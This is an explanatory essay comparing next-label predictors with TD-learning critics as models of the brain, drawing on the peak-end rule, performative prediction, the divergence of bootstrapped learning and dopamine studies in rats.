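| Prediction | Signal at each step (r) | Signal on stopping (z) | Continuation weight (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next label | 0 | the label | 0 at an override, otherwise 1 |
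| Discounted sum of rewards | the reward | 0 | a constant, such as 0.9 |
| Number of moves left in a game | 1 | 0 | 0 at the end, otherwise 1 |
| A robot's time to an obstacle | 1 | 0 | 0 once the obstacle is close, otherwise 1 |

The world continues after a prediction stops, including when an override stops it. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a racer's spouse, who may care less about when the race ends than about when the racer gets home for dinner.

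*General Value Function Networks* (2018) gives two examples that show the difference between predicting a sum and predicting whether an event will happen. An agent drives around at random and sometimes sees something red, and the signal is 1 at each sighting. If γ is always 0.99, the agent predicts how often it will see red in about the next hundred steps. If γ is 0.9 until red appears and the prediction stops there, the agent predicts whether it will see red within about ten steps, and sightings after the first don't affect the prediction.

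Sutton and colleagues tried their definition on a wheeled robot. One learner predicted how many steps, of about 30 milliseconds each, remained before the robot reached a wall, and its predictions came to match the actual counts. Another predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. The experimenters ran the robot on carpet, then suspended it in the air, then put it on a wood floor, and the predictions adjusted each time. Laptops could run thousands of such learners at once, each with its own signal. Byrnes similarly describes the brain as having separate predictors side by side for things like goosebumps, stress hormones and pain in an arm.

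Predictions can also serve as signals for other predictions. In *Horde*, one learner can estimate whether the robot is near an obstacle, and a second can use that estimate as its final signal to predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle when it reaches the end of a wall. *General Value Function Networks* also allows signals that depend on the agent's own predictions. A reward that depends on a prediction is therefore unusual but well-formed. General value functions are only a language for describing such quantities, so experiments are needed to find out which of them a brain learns.

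### Stubbed toes and cold water

Byrnes thinks the brain's value function is closer to the switch than to the sum, though he expects neither to be exactly right and doesn't think much else in his theory depends on the answer. His evidence is that when he stubs his toe, he doesn't think of 40 seconds of pain as twice as bad as 20, and five minutes later he wouldn't remember which was which.

Suppose the innate circuit supplies a label of −2 every 0.3 seconds while the toe hurts. The labels then add up to about −134 for the shorter pain and about −266 for the longer one. Just before the toe hits the door, the next label is −2 in both cases.

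A critic with steep discounting would be almost as insensitive to the pain's duration as the switch is. With γ at 0.9 per step of 0.3 seconds, its values for the two pains are −19.98 and −20.00. But this critic would also give almost no weight to lunch at the end of a ten-minute bus ride, because 0.9 to the power 2,000 is practically zero. Raising γ until lunch keeps half its weight makes the longer pain nearly twice as bad as the shorter one again. So no constant γ lets the critic both take lunch into account and ignore how long a toe hurts, whereas the switch does both.

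Byrnes connects the toe with the peak-end rule, the tendency of people to judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. How long it lasted matters little, which psychologists call duration neglect. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports the best-known demonstration. In one trial, thirty-two male students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but stayed unpleasant. About seven minutes after the second trial, expecting a third, they chose which of the two to repeat.

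Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial. They reported their discomfort throughout both trials on a scale from 0 to 14. It was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both, and in the long trial it then fell by an average of 2.65 points. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split 6 to 5 in favour of the short one. When the experimenters repeated the study without the running reports, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial.

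No sum of discomfort, discounted or not, explains this, because the long trial contains all the discomfort of the short one plus more. Predicting the next label doesn't explain it either. Both trials start in the same water, so the next label is the same for both, and students who predicted only that label should be indifferent. The same problem arises in an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, who showed people another person's discomfort ratings at five-minute intervals. People judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The first label in each series is 2, which is neither the peak nor the end.

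The switch might still favour the long trial if the context stays much the same throughout, perhaps because the student keeps thinking "left hand in cold water". The predictor then gets different labels for the same context and settles at their average. With discomfort of 8.4 for the first minute and about 7 for the last half minute, the average is 8.4 for the short trial and 7.9 for the long one. But if the discomfort built up slowly over the first minute, the short trial could have the lower average. An average also gives no special weight to the peak.

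These memories may not be evidence about a value function. One reason to think they are is that the students used them to decide what to do next, which is what a value function is for. Their choices correlated at 0.80 with which trial they remembered as causing more discomfort overall, but only at 0.16 with which they thought had lasted longer. However, a critic learns from many repetitions, and each student experienced each trial only once.

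Kahneman and colleagues doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the slowly warming water. Value functions are typically used to make this kind of choice. If they are right, the students' expectations in the moment would have favored the towel, even though their memories favored the longer trial. Just over half the students knew which trial had been longer, and on average the group judged it correctly. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students had this information but didn't attend to it when choosing. A predictor that had learned only the next label wouldn't have had the information, so the students must have got it from somewhere else, such as ordinary memory.

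Loewenstein and Ariely (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, object that the choice of the longer trial rules out only a plain sum. Someone who adds the final change to the total discomfort would score the series 2, 5, 8 at 15 + 3 = 18 and the series 2, 5, 8, 4 at 19 − 4 = 15. The longer series comes out as less bad, even though every minute of it counts toward the score.

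They also suggest that people leave out duration because of conversational conventions. A colleague who asks "How was the Grand Canyon?" is probably thinking of going and wants to know what a typical day there is like. Answering "wonderful" because two slightly pleasant weeks add up to a lot would mislead the colleague. In four parallel studies, Loewenstein and Ariely found that people paid more attention to duration when the form of the answer relied less on such conventions or on a standard of comparison. The earlier results they review are mixed. Duration had no significant effect on patients' ratings of colonoscopies that lasted from 4 to 67 minutes. But people rated unpleasant sounds as worse when they lasted longer, and duration affected ratings of pain from heat or pressure when the pain varied, though not when it was constant.

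The peak-end rule is well supported. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the available studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. Back (2025) reports that in judgements of well-being the effect depended on how the question was framed, for example whether it was global or more specific. A stored value should not change with the wording of a question, so at least part of the effect probably arises when people construct an answer. These findings count against the idea that people judge the past by a plain sum, but on their own they give the switch little support.

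### A jelly bean now, an injury tomorrow

The switch works worst when something pleasant comes first and something terrible comes later. Byrnes imagines a jelly bean that he can eat now, but if he does, a monster will bite off his arm tomorrow. If the taste has a label of 1 and the bite a label of −1,000, an undiscounted critic values eating the jelly bean at −999, while the expected next label is 1.

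Making the switch less abrupt helps less than it seems to. Suppose the target at each label is a weighted average, 99 per cent label and 1 per cent later output. If the taste produced one label and the bite came next, the target for eating would be 0.99 − 10, or about −9, and the jelly bean would go uneaten. But chewing takes longer than 0.3 seconds, so the taste produces more than one label. With just two, the bite's share falls to 1 per cent of 1 per cent, and the prediction rises to 0.9. Dinner, a hot shower and a night's sleep will all add labels before tomorrow, reducing the bite's share further.

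Byrnes replies that he wouldn't eat the jelly bean, because he would think ahead to tomorrow and the plan would then seem bad. Thoughts and plans are part of the predictor's context, so once he thinks of the monster, the input changes from "eat the jelly bean" to "eat the jelly bean and lose an arm". In a predictor that adds up weights, the jelly bean might have a weight of 1 and losing an arm a weight of −50, for an output of −49.

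For this to work, he has to know about the monster already, from a warning or by reasoning, because the labels that arrive between the jelly bean and the bite keep the predictor from learning to connect them. He also has to think of the monster before he eats, and the predictor has to give a very low output to the thought of losing an arm, although he has never lost one. The predictor might generalise from smaller injuries, or the thought might set off fear, which then supplies its own negative label.

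The low output is also fragile. If he eats the jelly bean anyway while thinking of the monster, the next label is 1 and the error is 50. The learning rule then raises the weight of every feature that was present, including the one for losing an arm. If each weight moves by one eighth of the error, as in the cracker example, that weight goes from −50 to −43.75. A few more jelly beans would make the thought of losing an arm much less of a deterrent, unless fear kept supplying negative labels.

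The two kinds of predictor differ most when nobody has noticed a consequence. Suppose a man enjoys coffee after dinner and then sleeps badly, but has never connected the two. Over many evenings, a summing critic can lower its estimate for the coffee even if he doesn't understand why. This only requires an event in between, such as feeling wide awake at eleven, that distinguishes the evenings with coffee and takes on the value of the bad night. A next-label predictor keeps predicting the taste, and the bad night would change its prediction only if he worked out the connection and then thought of it with the cup in front of him.

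Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short Term Gains, Long Term Pains*, studied how people learn when immediate and long-term rewards conflict, and found that cues about the current state of the task helped. This fits Byrnes's emphasis on context, but it doesn't favour the switch over a summing critic, which also needs such cues because it can't pass a later loss back through situations that its inputs don't distinguish.

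A brain might also avoid the choice between the next label and the sum by keeping more than one number. Indiana University's *future reward timeline* model predicts when each reward will come, with more detail for the near future than for the distant future. Part of the motivation is that a single number can hide the difference between a small reward soon and a larger one later. With γ at 0.9, for instance, a reward of 5 five steps from now counts for 2.95, almost the same as a reward of 3 now. A timeline for the jelly bean would keep the small gain now separate from the enormous loss tomorrow. A complete account would also need a rule for how someone weighs the two when deciding whether to eat it.

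## Learning speed, stability and self-confirming predictions

A predictor has to learn within a lifetime, whether it learns the next label or a sum of rewards. The proof that outputs settle at the expected next label gives no upper limit on how many repetitions this takes. It also assumes that the outputs don't affect the labels and that each context has its own number, and either assumption may fail in a brain.

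### Planning a month ahead

In the chain of three contexts, the label's influence moved back one context per pass. At that rate, with a time shift of 0.3 seconds, moving back a month would take almost nine million passes, which Byrnes rounds up to ten million. People plan a holiday a month ahead without having taken ten million holidays, which might seem to rule out brains learning this way.

Byrnes replies that real-life contexts overlap. On the bus to lunch, the view from the window keeps changing, but the thought "I'm getting lunch" lasts from the bus stop to the first bite. Suppose a predictor's output is the sum of the weights of the features present. All weights start at 0, and each update adds a quarter of the error to the weight of every feature present. At the first bite, the label is 1 and the error is 1, so the weight of the thought rises to 0.25. The next time the person stands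 at the bus stop thinking about lunch, ten minutes before the first bite, the output is already 0.25. A predictor with a separate number for each of the 2,000 moments would need 2,000 lunches before its output at the bus stop changed.

The same happens with the sweater upstairs. The sofa, the stairs and the wardrobe look nothing alike, and the climb takes about 100 time shifts, but the idea of the sweater stays in mind throughout. Finding the sweater cosy once therefore raises the predictor's output for the whole climb. Byrnes thinks step-by-step spread is rare in people and animals, if it happens at all. Recordings of dopamine neurons can help test this.

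A persistent context can also sustain a bad prediction. Byrnes takes his example from David Burns's book *Feeling Great*. Burns overcame a fear of heights by standing on a ladder. For 15 minutes nothing happened and he stayed terrified, and then the fear disappeared for good. In the circuit, being up high makes the predictor produce a strong fear output. The innate side receives no evidence either way, so it defers to the predictor, and the error is zero 3,000 times in a row. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem eventually overrides the predictor because staying on high alert wastes energy. Only then does the predictor receive a label of "calm", which changes its weights.

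Byrnes guesses that Burns stayed on the ladder for at least another five or ten seconds after calming down. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a label every 0.3 seconds, a single label during the calm would leave 90 per cent of the fear, five seconds would leave about 17 per cent, and ten seconds about 3 per cent. Someone who climbed down after fourteen minutes, still terrified, would have had no calm period and should be just as frightened the next time. A theory in which every harmless minute helps a little would instead predict somewhat less fear. The anecdote can't show which prediction is right, since Burns stayed until the fear had gone.

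For this fast learning to work, something other than the predictor's learning rule has to form the concept of lunch, activate it at the bus stop and keep it active until the food arrives. A toddler who doesn't know where the bus is going has no such thought, so her predictor has to work backwards from the restaurant one step at a time. The thought must also last long enough to span the delay and be specific to lunch. The sight of a bus shelter lasts a few seconds, so it can carry the prediction back only that far. The feeling of being awake lasts all day, but it is present whether or not lunch is coming, so the predictor can't use it to predict lunch. Byrnes's reply therefore moves most of the problem of long delays from the predictor to the system that forms thoughts and plans.

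### Interruptions

Over a month, the thought of a holiday comes and goes. Each time another thought replaces it, the ordinary learning rule moves the predictor's output for the holiday thought towards its output for the new thought.

Byrnes imagines doing maths homework and wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation. A fifth of a second later, his phone alarm reminds him of an appointment. Suppose the predictor outputs 3 for the square-root thought and −2 for the appointment. With a learning rate of 0.1, the output for the square-root thought falls to 2.5, although the alarm has nothing to do with the equation. After enough interruptions, the output for every thought would drift towards the average output for whatever tends to interrupt it.

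His remedy is to set the learning rate to zero for a moment when attention shifts, which he calls "TD learning with sporadic power outages". He thinks that cells in the striatum called cholinergic interneurons do this by briefly pausing their firing when something triggers an orienting reflex. This reflex turns an animal towards a sudden sound or movement. The output can then jump from 3 to −2 without any reward or change in the weights. When the person returns to the homework, the output for the square root is still 3. The same mechanism would keep a holiday appealing after a month of thinking about other things.

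The predictor learns only when the thought continues without interruption, so its outputs settle at the expected next label given that nothing interrupts. This change in what the outputs mean is useful if interruptions are unrelated to what would otherwise have happened.

But some interruptions are consequences of an earlier action. A cook who leaves a pan on high heat soon turns towards the smell of smoke, which is evidence that should lower the predictor's output for leaving the pan. An orienting reflex responds to the smoke as readily as to the phone. If learning stops at both, the predictor misses this evidence when its error is largest. It could still learn from the smoke if the cook keeps thinking about the pan afterwards, or if fear supplies a label while the pan is still part of the context. Otherwise the circuit needs a way to distinguish relevant alarms from irrelevant ones, which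 is hard without already knowing what causes what.

### Waiting for labels

On the ladder, any constant level of fear would have produced zero error during deferral. A predictor therefore keeps its initial output, right or wrong, if its context never changes and it never receives a label.

Occasional labels correct this, at a rate that is easy to calculate. Suppose a label arrives at each step with probability p, and otherwise the circuit defers. A label removes a fraction α of the error and a deferral removes none, so after one step

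expected error = old error × (1 − αp)

With p at 0.01 and α at 0.1, the error shrinks by a factor of 0.999 per step. Halving it takes about 690 steps, or three and a half minutes at 0.3 seconds each. About seven labels arrive in that time, close to the number a predictor trained only on labels would need. Deferral makes the learner wait longer for each label, but each label still reduces the error by about as much. Setting the switch to a mix of 1 per cent label and 99 per cent later output at every step would shrink the error at the same rate.

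Learning can be slow when the innate circuit rarely overrides the predictor. A commenter on Byrnes's post considers a circuit that does so for only one second a week. At one label every 0.3 seconds, halving the error would take about two weeks. The commenter argues that the predictor would need a high learning rate to learn anything in time, and that high learning rates make feedback loops unstable.

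Byrnes replies that innate reactions usually last longer than a second, because a frightened person tends to stay frightened in the same situation for at least five or ten seconds. He adds that the hippocampus can replay the fear with its context, perhaps ten more times over the next day or during sleep. Ten replays would give the predictor eleven times as many labels from the same event. But replay also changes how often the predictor trains on some moments relative to others, which can matter a great deal when contexts share weights.

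### Outputs that repeat

The same commenter points out that oscillating outputs, as well as constant ones, can have zero error in deferral. The rule compares the output now with the output one time shift later. If the shift is 0.3 seconds and the output is a wave that repeats every 0.3 seconds, the two are always equal, however large the wave. The commenter wonders whether epileptic seizures are an instability of this kind.

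Byrnes answers that the predictor computes its output from the context and its weights. If the context stays the same and the weights change slowly, the output has to stay the same too, so no wave can start. He adds that seizures have many causes and often begin in brain areas that he doesn't think make these predictions. The commenter replies that a real neuron can fire rhythmically while its input stays constant.

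That reply defeats Byrnes's argument for any predictor with internal dynamics, but it doesn't follow that training would produce a rhythm. Suppose the output is a + b × s(t), where s(t) is an internal rhythm in the shape of a sine wave with period T, and a and b are adjustable weights. If the circuit only defers, the average change in b per update is

change in b = −(α/2) × b × [1 − cos(2πδ/T)]

The bracket is never negative, so deferral never strengthens the rhythm. Deferral weakens it unless a whole number of periods fits exactly into the time shift. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a time shift of 0.3 seconds, a rhythm with a period of 0.4 seconds loses half its strength in about four seconds, while one with a period of 0.31 seconds takes over three minutes to lose half. A rhythm lasts indefinitely only if its period is 0.3 seconds, or a half, a third and so on of that.

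Constant labels remove even these rhythms, since a wave can't match a label that doesn't change. If labels arrive with probability 0.01 and at random points in the wave, the rhythm loses half its strength in about 1,400 steps, or seven minutes. In the commenter's example, labels of 1 and 0 alternate exactly in time with a square wave, so the wave fits all of them, but it is then a correct prediction.

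Delays in a brain also vary. If the time shift ranged evenly from 0.25 to 0.35 seconds, a rhythm with a period of 0.3 seconds would lose half its strength in about 24 seconds, even without labels. The objection is right about zero error, but a persistent oscillation would therefore need another cause. Two possible causes, which the formula doesn't cover, are that training changes the internal rhythm itself as well as its weight in the output, and that the output affects the body, which then changes the context.

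### Predictions that change their own labels

For digestive enzymes, the output does affect the body, and through it the labels, since a low output between meals prevents labels of 0. Another commenter concludes that the predictor can't be predicting the next label, because a low output would nearly always be followed by a high label. The commenter suggests that the predictor may instead be part of a control system, like a thermostat.

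Byrnes answers with a made-up numerical example. The context is always the same, the output can be anything from 0 to 10, and every label is either 0 or 10. The more enzymes the glands produce, the more often the innate circuit shuts them off.

| Output | Labels of 0 | Labels of 10 | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 90% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 1.8 | 85% | 15% | 1.5 |
| 1.7 | 83% | 17% | 1.7 |

At an output of 2, the average label is only 1, so learning lowers the output. At 1.8 the average label is still below the output, and at 1.7 they match and learning settles. The output then equals the expected next label, as in the proof, but the output also partly determines that label. Byrnes concedes that "prediction" usually suggests a forecast of something independent, and that the word fits a little awkwardly here.

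He also compares the predictor to someone driving a go-kart blindfolded, who steers away from whichever wall she expects to hit next. The commenter adds that if she steers by exactly the right amount, she becomes equally likely to hit either wall. An observer who compared her expectations with the walls she hit would then find no correlation and might conclude that she had no idea where the track went. For the same reason, a researcher who tests whether a brain signal predicts a bodily event can miss a good predictor if the body uses the signal to prevent the event.

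Machine learning researchers call such effects performative prediction. A prediction that changes what it predicts can make itself wrong or, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to a loan applicant it considers risky, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a predictor performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes its own predictions produce would leave it unchanged. An output of 1.7 is stable in this sense.

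A stable point may not exist. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining from scratch each time makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A predictor with a small learning rate would hover around one half, since every label moves it back toward that value.

Even when a stable point exists, retraining may not reach it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if outcomes are not too sensitive to the prediction. For a single output trained on squared error, the limit is 1, so a change in the output must change the average label by a smaller amount. In Byrnes's table, lowering the output from 1.8 to 1.7 raises the average label from 1.5 to 1.7, which is a sensitivity of 2 and above the limit.

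If we extend the table at the same slope, a predictor that starts at 1.8 and jumps each time to the average label goes to 1.5, then 2.1, 0.9 and 3.3, and the swings double every time. With a learning rate of 0.1, it goes from 1.8 to 1.77, 1.75 and 1.73, and settles at 1.7. Any learning rate below two thirds would work. Small updates work here because a higher output leads to lower labels, so the effect opposes the error. The theorem that Perdomo and colleagues prove for small updates has a stricter limit, at most one half in this case, because it also covers effects that reinforce the error.

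Small updates would not help if the effect were reinforcing. If the average label rose by 0.2 whenever the output rose by 0.1, an output slightly too high would produce labels higher still, and each update would widen the gap. Fear could work like this if the predictor set off a racing heart that then counted as innate evidence of danger. The effect in the ladder story is the opposite, since fear that lasts long enough eventually triggers a label of calm. At the extreme, an innate circuit could set the label equal to the predictor's current output. Every output would then be self-confirming, as Byrnes acknowledges, and the predictor would keep its random starting value forever.

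*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to learners that update after each outcome, like the salivation predictor. These learners converge to performative stability if their average error approaches that of the best fixed predictor chosen in hindsight. A learner typically meets this condition by reducing its learning rate over time, so that it stops fluctuating.

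A stable prediction may be neither useful nor as accurate as possible. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time after a forecast of 50 per cent, and each further point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the true chance of heads. The stable forecast is about 64.3 per cent, which matches the true chance it produces. A forecast of 75 per cent is too high, since the true chance is then 67.5 per cent, but its average squared error is lower, 0.225 instead of 0.230, because it makes the coin more predictable.

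Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning from steering, and the forecast of 75 per cent is a case of steering. The salivation circuit's rule moves the output towards each label without calculating how a different output would have changed that label, so it doesn't search for such forecasts. For the same reason, the rule doesn't ensure that 1.7 is a good amount of enzymes. That depends on the innate circuit, which sets the level that counts as too much.

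### Shared weights and runaway outputs

Shared weights let a single lunch change the output for a whole bus ride. They can also make bootstrapped learning diverge, with outputs growing without limit even though every label is small.

In this example, a scented candle makes a house smell of baking, twice as strongly in the kitchen as in the hall. There is nothing to eat, so a label of 0 follows the kitchen. The predictor has one weight, w, for the smell, so it outputs w in the hall and 2w in the kitchen. The correct weight is 0, which the predictor can represent.

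The weight starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. In the hall the output is 1 and the target is the kitchen's output of 2, so the error is 1 and the weight rises to 1.1. This also raises the kitchen's output to 2.2, so the target moves up as the hall's output rises toward it. Then the label of 0 arrives, and the error is −2.2. The smell is twice as strong in the kitchen, which doubles the update, so the weight falls by 0.44 to 0.66. Each walk through the house removes about a third of the weight, so it approaches 0.

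Now suppose the predictor learns in the hall on every walk but in the kitchen on only one walk in ten. Over ten walks, the ten updates in the hall each multiply the weight by 1.1, and the single update in the kitchen multiplies it by 0.6. Together they multiply the weight by about 1.56 every ten walks, so it never stops growing. For small learning rates, the weight grows only when there are more than four updates in the hall for each one in the kitchen.

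Leemon Baird published the best-known example of this kind in 1995. Every reward is 0 and the critic can represent the right answer exactly, yet its weights grow without limit. Textbooks attribute such failures to the combination of shared weights, bootstrapped targets, and training on situations in different proportions than the agent encounters them.

Learning from every moment of each walk prevents the problem, and a short argument shows why. Take a predictor that adds up weighted features, and let every label be 0. For a small learning rate, an update in deferral changes the sum of the squared weights by about

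2α × [P(c) × P(c′) − P(c)²]

The product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares, so this is at most α × [P(c′)² − P(c)²]. On the next step, c′ is the present context, so P(c′)² is subtracted and cancels the earlier positive term. Over a complete walk, only the squares of the first and last outputs remain. The final step, where the label is 0, adds −2α times the square of the last output, which makes the total negative unless both outputs are 0. If learning skips that step, the total is not guaranteed to be negative. When the labels are not 0, the same argument applies to the distance between the weights and their resting values.

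John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved the corresponding result for ordinary discounted critics in 1997. A critic that adds up weighted features converges if it trains on situations as often as its policy visits them. Proofs about learned features rely on similar conditions. Le Lan and colleagues, for instance, assume that a certain matrix always has an inverse, and they note that it does when situations appear in training as often as they do under the policy. Predictors that do more than add up features can diverge even when trained at these frequencies, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed one that does.

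Engineers often respond by taking targets from a frozen copy of the predictor and updating the copy after each round of training, as Maystre and colleagues did with their classifier. In reinforcement learning the copy is called a target network. Target networks became standard after DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen image. In another version, the copy's parameters move a small fraction of the way towards the predictor's after every step.

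In the house with the candle, a frozen copy keeps the target fixed during each round of training, but it doesn't change the final outcome. If the copy's weight is v, the target in the hall stays at 2v. When the predictor learns equally often in both rooms, its weight settles at 0.4v by the end of the round, so each new copy is smaller than the last and the weight approaches 0. When it learns in the kitchen once for every ten times in the hall, its weight settles at 1.43v, and the copies grow by 43 per cent per round. The dividing line is again one kitchen update for every four in the hall.

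This agrees with a recent theorem by van der Werf, Rozada and Marques (2026) in *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping*. They compare how strongly a change in the copy shifts each update with how quickly the predictor closes the gap to a fixed target. Without noise, learning converges if the first is smaller than the second. With noisy samples, the condition is somewhat stricter, and the predictor ends up in a region around the right answer. Waiting longer before each copy increases the progress made in each round, but changes neither the condition nor the size of that region. The theorem assumes that every sample is independent of the one before, unlike in a walk through a house. For neural networks, van der Werf and colleagues assume the necessary properties without claiming that every network has them.

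A frozen copy can help more when there are many weights. Ordinary updates change some weights much faster than others, and a fast weight can keep moving its own target before a slower one has had time to correct it. If the copy stays fixed for long enough, both weights settle before the target changes. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves a result of this kind for Q-learning, in which the target uses the best available next action. Under certain conditions on the features and the data, the weights converge to the exact solution if the copy is either replaced at long enough intervals or updated gradually at a slow enough rate.

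Earlier results had similar restrictions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Munos and Szepesvári with sufficient conditions in 2008 for learners that refit to the entire dataset each round, and Zhang and colleagues with a proof in 2021 for predictors that add up features and change faster than their copy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that second version converges, but a penalty on large weights shifts the solution it reaches.

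Other remedies address different ingredients. The survey describes methods from 2009 that replace the TD update with true gradient descent on a fixed measure of error. With weighted features, these methods converge whatever the proportions. Lim and Lee (2024) add a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. A strong enough penalty would stop the growth in the house with the candle, but in a house with real biscuits it would also cause too little salivation.

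Byrnes's circuit has no frozen copy, because the later output comes from the same weights as the earlier one. To the extent that the circuit adds up features, learning from each moment as it comes protects it from divergence. Both of his additions weaken that protection, because replay repeats some moments more than others and suspended learning leaves some out. For example, if walking into the kitchen reliably triggered an orienting reflex that suspended learning, the predictor might keep learning in the hall but miss the label in the kitchen that should correct it. Neither addition necessarily causes divergence, since learning in the kitchen could fall to a third of its normal frequency without harm. Because neurons have a maximum firing rate, divergence in a brain would appear as an output stuck at its maximum.

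## Evidence from animal learning and the brain

A predictor trained only on labels would often behave like one that also trains on its own later outputs. Either could make someone salivate at a cracker on its way to the mouth, because a label arrives a moment later. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a cue that comes before another predictive cue but never before the reward itself.

### A cue that never precedes food

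About a century ago, Pavlov's laboratory taught a dog that a ticking metronome came before food, and the dog began to salivate at the sound. The experimenter then showed it a black square just before the ticking, without giving any food. After several pairings, the dog salivated at the square too, an effect psychologists call second-order conditioning.

A predictor trained only on labels can't learn this. The innate circuit detects no food when the square appears or the metronome ticks. If it eventually supplies a label because the dog has salivated for a long time without eating, that label is 0. A longer memory for the square wouldn't help, since the only outcome to pair it with is the absence of food.

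A bootstrapped predictor can do second-order learning because its output for the ticking serves as the target for the square. Suppose the output for the ticking is already 8, the learning rate is 0.25, and the ticking gets a label of 0 each time it ends without food. At the first pairing, the square's output rises from 0 to 2, while the ticking's falls to 6. After the second pairing the outputs are 3 and 4.5, and after the third they are both about 3.4. From the fifth pairing on, the square's output falls too, because the ticking's output is now below it. Second-order learning in this model is therefore temporary unless food sometimes follows the ticking again.

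The dog might also have reached the same result by inference. It could learn that the square comes before the ticking, remember that the ticking comes before food, and so expect food after the square. In Byrnes's theory, this needs no additional mechanism. The square brings the ticking to mind, the thought of the ticking becomes part of the predictor's context, and the predictor already has a weight for that thought. So a brain with a label-only predictor and a good model of the world could pass the second-order test.

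Other procedures help separate inference from bootstrapping. In sensory preconditioning, the experimenter first pairs the square with the ticking, while both are still neutral to the dog, and then pairs the ticking with food. In devaluation, the experimenter makes the food unattractive after training, for example by making the animal ill, and tests whether the animal still responds to the cue.

| Procedure | Predictor trained on labels only | Predictor also trained on its later outputs | Inference over a learned model |
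|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order conditioning | no response to the square | response to the square | response to the square |
| Sensory preconditioning | no response to the square | no response to the square | response to the square |
| Devaluation after training | response to the ticking persists | response to the ticking persists | response to the ticking drops at once |

The bootstrapped predictor fails at sensory preconditioning because its output for the ticking is still 0 when that output serves as the training target for the square. Devaluing the food doesn't change the cue's stored value until the animal meets the cue and the spoiled food again.

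Animals can use inference to adjust their behaviour when a reward loses value. Wassum (2022), in *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making*, reviews experiments in which rats respond less to a cue or a lever once the particular food associated with it has lost its appeal, even without a chance to relearn. This ability depends on the basolateral amygdala, which has dense connections to the front of the cortex. Rats with damage there still approach food cues, but devaluing the food no longer changes their behaviour. The same brain therefore appears to store both detailed memories of outcomes and cruder information, and researchers studying second-order conditioning have to establish which one the animal is using.

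### Silencing dopamine at the cue

Most of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release in the striatum and elsewhere. In trained animals, these neurons fire a brief burst after an unexpected reward, fire less after an expected one, and fall below their resting rate when an expected reward doesn't arrive. They also fire at a cue that predicts a reward. The error term in TD learning, r + γP(c′) − P(c), behaves the same way. When a surprising cue appears, there is no reward yet, but the prediction rises, so the error is positive.

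Despite the resemblance, the burst at the cue might only signal how promising the cue is and teach the animal nothing. In *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested this on 16 rats. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, so that a laser could silence dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies much of the striatum's dopamine.

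The rats learned that a visual cue came before a food reward. In two more sessions, the visual cue appeared without food, preceded by one of two new sounds, C or D. On trials with C, the laser silenced the dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds, starting half a second before the visual cue. On trials with D, the same silencing came two to three minutes after the visual cue ended. When each sound was later played alone, the rats spent less time at the food port during C than during D, so suppressing the dopamine burst at the visual cue had impaired learning about the sound before it.

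This result has two explanations. The burst could be the error, P(c′) − P(c), or the prediction itself, P(c′). In either case, silencing it removes the signal the animal needs to learn about the sound.

Maes and colleagues used a phenomenon called blocking to test whether the burst carried a prediction or an error. When one cue already predicts food, rats learn little about a second cue presented with it, because the food does not surprise them. If the burst carried the prediction, silencing it would make the food surprising again, and the rats would learn about the added cue. But they responded equally little to an added sound whether the laser had silenced the burst or fired minutes later, and they responded more to a control sound presented with a cue that had never predicted food. Apparently the prediction was still there and blocked learning, while the error that should have taught the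 rats about the earlier sound was missing.

The effect on second-order conditioning is modest. The reported P value of 0.03 is one-sided, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.06. But a separate group of rats that had not been in the blocking experiment showed the same result, and rats without the light-sensitive protein learned about both sounds. The blocking half of the argument relies on finding no difference in 16 animals, so a small difference could have gone undetected.

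A harder problem is that the experiment doesn't show what the rats learned. Maes and colleagues note that it doesn't settle whether the error concerns value or something else. They cite older evidence that second-order conditioning links a cue to a response without involving any memory of the outcome, which would support the stored-number explanation. But they also cite experiments in which dopamine was necessary for sensory preconditioning, where animals learn about cues that have no value at the time. If dopamine helps rats learn that one event follows another, the laser may have kept them from learning that the sound came before the visual cue.

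Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, triggered dopamine bursts while rats learned about cues, with and without rewards. The cues became associated with the events that followed them but did not gain value of their own. The review *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* lists several other studies that challenge the view that dopamine errors concern only value.

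Even if that view is wrong, the brain may still bootstrap, since a TD rule works for expectations of sounds as well as of food. But given the challenge, we can't conclude that the predictor is a critic just because dopamine carries a TD error.

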